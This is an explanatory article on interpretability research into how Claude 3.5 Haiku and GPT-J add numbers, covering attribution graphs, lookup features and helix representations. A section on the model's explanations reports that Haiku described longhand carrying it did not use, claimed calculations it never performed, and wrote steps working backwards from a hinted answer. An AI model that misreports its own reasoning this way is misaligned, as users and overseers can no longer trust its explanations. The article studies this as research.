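# How language models do arithmetic and write poems and long stories without a calculator

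## How a language model turns text into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the network mainly to predict the next piece of a passage from the text before it. The network's response to its input depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. Developers run a huge amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjust the weights so that the actual next piece would have scored slightly higher. Later training turns the predictor into an assistant, but it still produces text one piece at a time.

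Nobody programs a language model with rules for spelling, rhyme or arithmetic. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Yet the trained network can add two numbers, end a line on a rhyme and keep track of a story's characters. Understanding how requires a rough picture of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

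### From a prompt to the next word

Before the network processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a line break or a number. "Tower" is probably one token, but "Eiffel" may be split into several.

Tokenizers treat numbers differently from model to model. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three openly available models of six to eight billion weights have a single token for each whole number from 0 up to a limit: 361 in GPT-J, 557 in Pythia-6.9B, and 999 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their tokenizers split larger numbers into several tokens. Even when numbers have their own tokens, the vocabulary only lists them and doesn't mark 59 as one less than 60, so training has to build that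 relation into the weights.

The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. This list is the starting content of the residual stream, the running list that the model keeps at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back:

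new list = old list + attention output + MLP output

The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer only adds to the list, so later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless another layer has cancelled it.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers. At the end of the prompt, it could use only the token "in", so it could do no better than predict the token that most often follows "in", perhaps "the". The information it needs is a few positions back, and attention heads in the layers copy that information forward. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. The head copies a third quantity, the value, so where it copies from is determined separately from what it copies. GPT-J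 has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list there by a grid of weights to get the activity of a large set of simple units called neurons, typically four for each number in the list. It then applies a simple function to each neuron's activity, such as one that turns negative values into zero, and multiplies the results by a second grid to get a list of the original length. In symbols, the layer adds *W*₂σ(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ to the stream, where *h* is the list, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the grids, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constants and σ is the simple function. Barez and colleagues say MLP layers often retrieve facts, so in the example it is plausible that MLP layers supply "Paris" from "Eiffel Tower" and attention heads carry what is needed to the final position.

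After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. A token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is therefore about 20 times as probable. The full computation, from embeddings to probabilities, is called a forward pass.

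Picking the token is a separate and much simpler step. *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes that one typically either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the choice is "Paris". The software appends it and runs the model again on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" to get the next token, perhaps a full stop. A story of a thousand tokens takes a thousand such rounds.

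### No built-in calculator

A language model has no calculator, even though it runs on chips that do little except arithmetic. GPT-J has about six billion weights, and it multiplies by nearly all of them to process a single token. Those multiplications combine the weights with the model's internal activity. If a user types "23+45=", no component receives the quantities 23 and 45 with an instruction to add them. The model also does additions in the residual stream, but adding the list for "23" to the list for "45" gives the list for "68" only if training happens to have arranged the lists that way.

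Some products let a model send a sum to a calculator program. Without one, the model has to add using its weights. Any procedure for adding formed there during training because it made text containing sums easier to predict.

For small numbers, the weights could simply store the answers. With both numbers running from 0 to 99, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 problems, and a network with billions of weights has room for a table that large. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Scores like these don't show whether a model looks up stored answers or calculates them, which is one reason to look inside the model.

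With longer numbers the table becomes impossible. There are 90 million eight-digit numbers, which make 90 million × 90 million = 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs. Counting *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* as one problem still leaves about four quadrillion. If each number takes three tokens, a written-out sum takes about eleven, and the full list would take about 45 quadrillion. Barez and colleagues mention models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. A corpus a hundred times that size, containing only eight-digit sums, would cover roughly one problem in 800. A model that reliably gets such sums right must be putting answers together from smaller parts. It may well have memorised those parts, much as schoolchildren learn one-digit sums by heart and then use them on longer ones.

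### Work inside a pass and work on the page

A model can do that assembling in two places: inside a single forward pass, or in the text it has already written.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the work a model does inside a pass. The model studied was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model represents Texas internally on the way to its answer, although the word "Texas" appears nowhere in the text, and that it also uses a shortcut that skips this step.

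The same model could instead write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". The intermediate result, "Texas", is then a token in the text, and every later pass takes it as input. Researchers call this kind of written-out working a chain of thought. It lets the model use more layers of computation in sequence than a single pass allows. A pass through GPT-J has 28 layers, however hard the problem is, but once a result is written down, the next pass can process it through all 28 layers again.

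Internal activity at earlier positions remains available when the model writes a new token. Each position draws only on itself and the positions before it, so adding a token leaves the earlier activity unchanged, and attention heads at the new position can copy from it. Something the model computes at a line break but never writes down can therefore affect a word several tokens later. This makes it possible to look ahead when writing verse, even though the model produces one token at a time. But unwritten results can only move up through the layers. A head in layer 10 can copy what an earlier position held on entering layer 10, but not what that position held by layer 20. For lower layers to use a later layer's result, the model must write it as a token, which then enters the network at the first layer.

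### Reading activity and interfering with it

Examining a model's billions of weights directly explains very little, so researchers have built tools for finding the parts that matter. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier that they train on a model's internal activity. For example, they might record the residual stream at the final "in" of many sentences about landmarks, half in France and half in Italy, and train a probe to tell the two countries apart. If the probe also works on new sentences, the country can be decoded from the activity. Barez and colleagues recommend checking such results against a control with random labels. If a probe does nearly as well on the control, its success comes from its own flexibility.

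Even a good probe shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens from its present activity, but no one would conclude from this that the model plans.

In real networks too, probes can find information that the model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could accurately read the count from the positions where the objects were, but changing the activity there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the activity flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026)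 compared features that mattered to both a probe and the model with features that mattered only to the probe. Switching off the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more than switching off the same number of probe-only ones. Showing that a model uses a piece of information therefore requires changing that information inside the model and checking whether the output changes.

Activation patching transplants activity from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, uses three passes. The first runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and the second runs "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but replaces the activity at one layer and one position with the activity from the same place in the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that spot carried enough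 information to change the answer; if nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. Other names for the technique include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024). It suits arithmetic well. If the activity for 31 replaces the activity for 23 in "23+45=", the logit of 76 should rise and the logit of 68 should fall.

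In ablation, researchers switch off a component to see what the model can no longer do. Lindsey and colleagues used a stronger version on the Dallas prompt, pushing the activity of chosen features below zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals when they suppressed the features for Dallas, and gave completions that weren't capitals when they suppressed a group that promotes saying a capital. An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a redundant route may take over when the usual one is gone.

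In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activity, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction and α sets the strength. A common way to find *v* is to average the activity over prompts that show some property and subtract the average over prompts that don't. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with individual features. They suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and turned on the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state on its way to the capital, since they altered its representation of the state and left the request for a capital alone. A weakness of steering is that a strong enough push can produce the expected output by a route the model doesn't normally take.

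All of this is easier when the part being switched on or off has a clear meaning. Most single neurons don't have one, because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an auxiliary model that takes the same input as an MLP layer and imitates its output, using a much larger set of features of which only a few are active at once. Hanna and Ameisen studied how Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, continues "Someone who handles financial records is". When the model writes "an", a feature for "accountant" is already active, though the model hasn't written that word yet. Across their examples that called for "an", setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where the model had failed made it more likely.

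A transcoder only approximates the real layers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a version with 30 million features, each of which can write to all later layers, following the method in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer test model, a full replacement of this type chose the same top token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Researchers correct for the differences by adding error terms for each prompt. They also take the attention patterns from the original run, so the method can't explain why an attention head copied from one position rather than another.

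A transcoder can also get the steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true steps are known to show that a transcoder can match the model's behaviour while replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. This error would tend to hide a step such as Texas rather than invent one, which is somewhat reassuring in the Dallas case. Lindsey and colleagues treat their diagrams as hypotheses and give most weight to whether interventions on the original model change what it writes. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

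## Adding 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The main analysis of this case is in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues extend it to other kinds of text. The researchers included "calc:" because a small 18-layer research model adds much better with it, though Haiku doesn't need it. On sums of this form, Haiku's top choice was always right, and the small model's was right 98.6% of the time.

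Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the model uses two calculations running side by side, one rough and one exact. The researchers did not find a full table of memorised sums or the longhand method that children learn at school (6 plus 9 is 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and 3 plus 5 plus 1 is 9), though one might guess either. Longhand would be awkward for the model because it yields the last digit first, and Haiku has a single token for 95, so it needs both digits by the end of one forward pass.

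### A rough sum and an exact last digit

The researchers traced the sum with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt and their effects on each other. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight connecting them. The arrows arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers could start at the output "95" and work backwards to see where its score came from.

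The graph begins with features on the two numbers. One feature active on "36" responds to numbers ending in 6 and, according to *Circuit Tracing*, to "six" and "June". Others respond to 36 itself or to numbers of roughly that size. The token "59" has a similar set. Attention heads copy this information to the equals sign, where the calculation takes place.

On the exact path, the last-digit features activate a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds into one for sums near 92. The researchers assigned these labels by hand, and each stands for a fuzzy range, so it doesn't matter that 36 plus 60 is 96, not 92. *Circuit Tracing* also describes a path of medium precision. The paths feed into a feature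 for sums whose last two digits are 95.

Neither path alone can determine the answer. The exact path favours numbers ending in 5, from 5 to 195, and the rough path favours numbers near 92. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5, so if "near 92" means 88 to 97, the answer is 95.

Both paths add to the logits, so the model doesn't need a separate step to compare two lists of candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rough path gives 92 a score of 10 and every other number one point less for each step away from 92, down to zero, while the exact path adds 5 points to every number ending in 5. Then 95 has the highest total, with 12 points to 92's 10.

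| Candidate | Rough path | Exact path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 92 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 94 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 95 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| 105 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The model answers 95, although neither path alone singles out that number. If 95 scored 2 points higher than 92, it would be about seven times as probable.

This procedure has no carry step. Longhand addition needs one because the tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to only 8, and the extra ten comes from adding 6 and 9 in the ones column. The rough path works with the size of the whole numbers. It treats 59 as close to 60, not as a 5 in the tens column, so its estimate already includes the extra ten. The estimate must still be precise enough to distinguish 95 from 85. If it were 89, it would be closer to 85, and the model would give the same answer as someone who forgot to carry the 1.

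### How the plots exposed the lookup features

A label such as "sum near 92" is an interpretation of what a feature represents, and it is hard to check in most text. Checking is easier for addition because there are only 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99. The researchers ran all of them and recorded how active each feature was at the equals sign. They plotted each feature's results on a square, with *a* along one side and *b* along the other.

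The pattern on the square shows what the feature responds to. If the feature depends on only one of the two numbers, the plot has stripes parallel to a side. A feature for a single sum gives a diagonal line, and a feature for sums near 92 gives a broad diagonal band. For example, 36+59, 37+58 and 38+57 lie on the same diagonal. A feature that responds only when the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9 gives a grid of 100 points, ten apart in each direction.

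Without the plots, the researchers had misidentified some of these features. From examples in ordinary text, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because the next number tended to end in 5. The two look different on the square. A true "sum ends in 5" feature is active at 1,000 points along 20 diagonal lines, including 32+63 and 41+54. The "6 plus 9" feature responds only to its own pair of digits. The researchers call it a lookup feature because it works like one entry in a memorised table. A full table for last digits has 100 entries, or 55 if the order of the digits doesn't matter, compared with 10,000 for a table of all the sums.

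*Circuit Tracing* also gives a mathematical reason why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose it reads the two numbers directly. Write *u*(*a*) for what the first number contributes, *v*(*b*) for what the second contributes, and *t* for the threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1+4 and on 2+3:

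*u*(1) + *v*(4) > *t* and *u*(2) + *v*(3) > *t*

Adding the two inequalities and regrouping the terms gives:

[*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)] > 2*t*

At least one of the brackets must then be greater than *t*, so the feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, neither of which makes 5. A general sum feature therefore can't be built in one step. It can be built in two, with one lookup feature that responds to 1 and 4, another that responds to 2 and 3, and a later feature that responds to either lookup feature. The same restriction applies to the model's own neurons and to the transcoder's features, which is some evidence that lookup features aren't just a product of the transcoder.

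The researchers found the same arrangement when they examined the connections between addition features independently of any one prompt. Features for numbers ending in 5, for example, receive input from both "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". Almost no feature represents the complete answer before the last few layers. Some of the plots have a repeating pattern like that of the neurons Kantamneni and Tegmark describe in terms of numbers placed on circles.

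### Switching off one path

If the two paths are separate, disabling one should leave the other working. The researchers tested this by setting the activity of each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value. Doing this to the "ends in 6" features also suppressed the lookup feature and the features for sums ending in 5, but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98. When the researchers suppressed the features for the approximate size of the two numbers, the rough path stopped working and the last-digit path continued to work.

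The answer 98 still has the right tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9, as if the model had added the remaining digit to itself. By that logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12. But the model answered 91, and *Circuit Tracing* warns against reading much into such patterns. These tests are good evidence that the last digit and the size of the answer come from different places, but they can't be used to predict the exact wrong answer.

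Suppressing the lookup feature spread the model's probabilities over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the later feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range, perhaps because the output then depended mostly on the "near 92" features. These results warrant some caution because the researchers usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

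### The same feature in tables and citations

The "6 plus 9" feature also activates on text with no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues looked through passages that activated it and often found a hidden addition whose answer ended in 5.

One passage is a scanned table of astronomical measurements, each with a start time and an end time. The last measurement starts at minute 6, and the earlier ones lasted between 38 and 39 minutes. The feature is active where the model has to give the minute the last measurement ends, which is 45.

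Another is a table of business costs that rise by about $9,000 a month, in which $35,820 follows $26,880. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as an increase of $8,970, but that would make $35,850, so the table's arithmetic is slightly off. The feature presumably matters for the thousands, where 26 plus roughly 9 gives 35.

The third and most surprising example is a text on tissue engineering that cites an article in the journal *Polymer* as "36, 837, 1995", meaning volume 36, page 837, published in 1995. *Polymer* started in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36. The passage doesn't mention when the journal started, so the model has to supply that from its weights. The last two digits of the year are then 59 plus 36, the original sum with its terms swapped.

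The attribution graph for this citation contains five features that the researchers recognised from the plain arithmetic prompts. It also contains one group of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in years ending in 0. Here too, the first group gives the approximate size of the number and the second gives its last digit.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the "6 plus 9" lookup feature with one for "9 plus 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 plus 9 is 18. This is clearer evidence than the 98 and 91 above, because the researchers put in a specific table entry and got the matching digit. It also counts against the idea that the model had merely memorised the citation, because there would be no particular reason for a memorised year to change by three.

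It is still unclear how the model gets to the addition. It has to recognise that the text is a citation, work out that the year depends on the volume number, and bring the right two numbers together. Lindsey and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Holding back an intermediate result

In all these examples, the sum is the next thing to write, but in other problems it is only an intermediate step. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27, which requires it to use the sum 9 without writing it.

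According to the attribution graph, the features for 4 plus 5 have two effects. By default, they raise the score of the token "9", just as they would for "4+5=". But the prompt also activates features for the type of expression, which indicate that a multiplication is still to come. When these are active, the 4-plus-5 features feed later features that use 9 as an input, and these lead to 27. The model can therefore use one set of lookup features for both purposes, and the surrounding text determines which effect prevails.

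All of this has to happen in a single forward pass, so the 9 must be available early enough for later layers to multiply it by 3. Lindsey and colleagues present this as a strategy the model may use more generally, but there is less evidence for it than for the two paths in 36+59.

### How the model explained its answer

The researchers also asked Haiku, in an ordinary conversation, to give the sum in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked for a brief explanation, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

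Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the model uses longhand in conversation and the two-path method only after "calc:". They computed the graph for the conversational answer and found the same set of features as before. So the reply gives a good way to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't describe what happened in the network. The part about 6 and 9 corresponds to the lookup feature, but the carry has no counterpart.

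The mismatch is less strange because the model learned to explain addition and to do it in different ways. Its training text contains many explanations by people who learned longhand addition at school, so a model that gets good at predicting this text will explain addition the same way. It learned to give correct sums from training that made the right number more probable. The training text doesn't describe the resulting procedure, and ordinary next-token training doesn't check an explanation against the internal activity that produced the answer.

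In this exchange, Haiku wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought written before the answer can help, but it can also be misleading. Anthropic reports that when Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, it had features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Haiku sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

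### What the graph leaves out

The method worked well on a quarter of prompts, and addition is an especially favourable case even among those, because the researchers could test every feature on every problem. They can't test a feature that responds to harmful requests, for example, on every possible request. If they mislabelled features even in arithmetic, their labels in less orderly subjects are probably worse.

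The largest transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, so readable features don't account for a good part of the model's activity. The researchers then prune the graph to make it legible, which typically removes nine out of ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Even after pruning, Anthropic estimates that understanding a prompt of a few dozen words takes several hours.

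To test whether a transcoder-based copy goes through the same steps as the original, the researchers made the same change in both versions of the 18-layer model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer. Claims about which features matter for the answer, 95, are therefore safer than claims about the exact steps between them.

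The largest gap is that the graphs don't explain attention patterns. This matters less for addition, because most of the interesting computation happens after the attention heads have copied the information to the equals sign. In other tasks, it can make the explanation useless. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that marks the text after "(B)", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

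Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have since worked together to replicate and extend the method, and they describe this work on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Their work supports the method more than the 36+59 result, because outside researchers can't repeat those experiments without Haiku's weights, which Anthropic hasn't released. They have to study addition in models whose weights are public.

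## Numbers on a helix in GPT-J

GPT-J, one of these public models, dates from 2021 and adds less reliably than Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.1 8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark focused on it because its MLP layers are simpler than Llama's, and they repeated the main tests on Llama and Pythia-6.9B. They started at an earlier step than the Haiku researchers, by studying how the model represents a single number before it adds anything.

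### One line and four circles

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" examines GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for every whole number from 0 to 360. From 0 to 99, the activity's position along the direction in which it varies most changes almost linearly with the number. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, also shows strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. So GPT-J represents 36 as similar to 35 and 37 in size, and as similar to 26 and 46 in its last digit.

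A point that moves steadily forward while going round a circle traces a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number by a generalised helix, with one forward direction and several circles:

helix(*a*) = *C* × *B*(*a*)

*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle. *C* is a grid of weights, the same for every number, that converts the nine entries into the 4,096 values in GPT-J's residual stream.

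The first entry, *a*, gives the size of the number. On a circle with period *T*, the number sits *a*/*T* turns from the start. Whole turns don't change its position, so the position gives the remainder when *a* is divided by *T*. The period-10 circle therefore gives the last digit, the period-100 circle the last two digits, and the period-5 circle the remainder after division by 5. The period-2 circle has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd.

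Kantamneni and Tegmark used some judgement in choosing the periods. They included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The wave with period 2 disappeared from their analysis when they added a single number, 361, though later tests showed that GPT-J does use that wave. The helix describes the numbers from 0 to 99. The straight-line pattern jumps at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

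### Putting the helix into the model

A formula can fit a model's activity without describing anything the model uses. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers used a variant of activation patching. They took a sum that GPT-J gets right, such as 36+59, and another with a different first number, such as 23+59. While the model processed the second sum, they replaced the activity at "23" with the helix formula's approximation of the activity for 36, rather than the real activity. They measured how much this raised the logit of 95, the answer to the first sum.

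Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, the real activity raised the logit by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix raised it by 7.21. Circles without the line reached 6.83, so the circles account for most of the helix's effect. The researchers also tried two alternatives with the same number of parameters. One kept the nine directions in which the activity varies most (its principal components) and reached 6.13. The other, a polynomial in *a* (a smooth curve with no built-in repetition), reached only 3.09.

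Other checks also support the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no useful effect on the output, so the formula isn't so flexible that it fits any data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the remaining 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as removing all the activity at that position.

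The helix does less well on some other tasks:

| Task | Real activity | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| remainder of *a* after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| *x* − *a* = 0, find *x* | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

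The principal components outperform the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation is the oddest case because its answer is *a*, so the model only has to copy the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has further structure that addition doesn't need.

### Adding by turning

Circles are useful for addition because turning by one angle and then another adds the two angles. The idea that a neural network might add this way came from a much smaller model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, trained only on modular addition. In modular addition, the count starts again at 0 when it reaches a limit, which was 113 in their study. Hours on a clock work the same way with a limit of 12, so 8 plus 6 is 2.

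Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right and nearly all the others wrong, as a network that had memorised its examples would. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it began to get the others right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The team found that the general method had been forming gradually in the weights while memorised answers still interfered, and that the jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

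The general method uses trigonometric identities that many people meet at school. Write *w* for the angle by which one step turns a given circle. From the positions of *a* and *b*, the network computes the position of their sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

It then scores every candidate answer *c* by how close it lies to that position:

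cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*)

The score is 1 when *c* is the right answer and lower otherwise. A network can do this last step easily because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each candidate and can be stored as weights.

On a slowly turning circle, however, neighbouring candidates get almost the same score. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) compares this to finding the peak of a rather flat curve. The network overcomes the difficulty by using several circles that turn at different speeds. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed those five frequencies from its activity, but performance improved slightly when they removed all the others instead. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named this method the clock algorithm.

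Ordinary addition has no limit at which it starts again, but each circle of the helix does, so the same method applies. For 36+59 it works like this:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | about 95 |
| Period 100 | 0.36 turn | 0.59 turn | 0.95 turn | last two digits near 95 |
| Period 10 | 0.6 turn | 0.9 turn | 1.5 turns, leaving 0.5 | ends in 5 |
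| Period 5 | 0.2 turn | 0.8 turn | 1 turn, leaving 0 | multiple of 5 |
| Period 2 | 0 turns | 0.5 turn | 0.5 turn | odd |

On the period-10 circle, 0.6 of a turn plus 0.9 of a turn is one and a half turns. The full turn drops out, leaving half a turn, which is the position of the digit 5. The dropped turn corresponds to the 1 carried in written addition. As in Haiku, the procedure needs no carry step, because the line and the period-100 circle already represent the size of the whole sum.

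To see how the circles combine, suppose that the model adds up the four cosine scores with equal weight. GPT-J's real weighting is messier than this, but the simple version already accounts for a good deal:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
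| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The small circles separate 95 sharply from its neighbours, but 85 is a close second because it differs from 95 only on the largest circle. A model that adds this way should therefore be wrong by exactly 10 much more often than by 1, and GPT-J is. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high.

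GPT-J's errors of 10 don't seem to come from failing to carry. If they did, answers that are 10 too low should appear mainly where the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference. They therefore place the fault in the final step, which turns the sum's position into logits. GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 and slope gently down towards larger numbers, which would explain why its answers are more often too low than too high.

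The 195 in the table gets a perfect score because none of the four circles can separate numbers that are 100 apart, but the line can. Many of the neurons that write the answer also have a period of 200, which Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest may serve the same purpose as the line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether positions on a line would be enough for addition, without the circles. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activity for the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was excellent (an *R*² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect). They then added pairs of points on the line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. On a line that runs to 100, the difference between 94 and 95 is 1% of the length, so a little noise can hide it. On the period-10 circle, the same difference is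 a tenth of a turn. They therefore suspect that the circles protect the sum against noise, though they call their test preliminary.

### The four steps in GPT-J

In GPT-J, whose layers run from 0 to 27, the researchers traced the sum through four steps.

First, the model represents each number as a helix at that number's own token. The fit to the helix improves sharply in layer 0, the first layer, so the token embeddings alone aren't enough.

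Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy both helices to the last token, where the model will write the answer. Patching just 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads restored 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 mainly carry the two original numbers. Four, in layers 15 to 18, carry a mixture of the original numbers and the sum. The remaining five, near the end of the model, pass the sum to the logits.

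In the third step, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. Over these layers, the formula helix(*a* + *b*) describes the MLP output increasingly well, and most of that output affects the answer only through later layers. At some layers, the nine-parameter helix for the sum describes the activity at the last token better than 27 principal components do.

MLP layers 19 to 27 then read the sum's helix and raise the logits of matching answers. The researchers draw the boundary at layer 19 mainly because, from there on, the helix fits the MLP output less well and more of that output acts on the logits directly. Eleven of the 28 MLP layers account for 95% of the total MLP effect.

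### How the MLPs combine two numbers

The actual addition happens in the third step, the one step Kantamneni and Tegmark can't explain. They show that the helices for 36 and 59 go into these layers and that a helix for 95 comes out.

The trigonometric identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on *a*, such as cos(*wa*), by one that depends on *b*. GPT-J's MLP layers have no component for multiplying two such quantities, but the curved function they apply to each neuron can produce products indirectly. Because (*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)² = 4*xy*, neurons that roughly square their inputs could help a network approximate a product. Kantamneni and Tegmark think GPT-J does something equivalent to the identities, but they couldn't isolate it.

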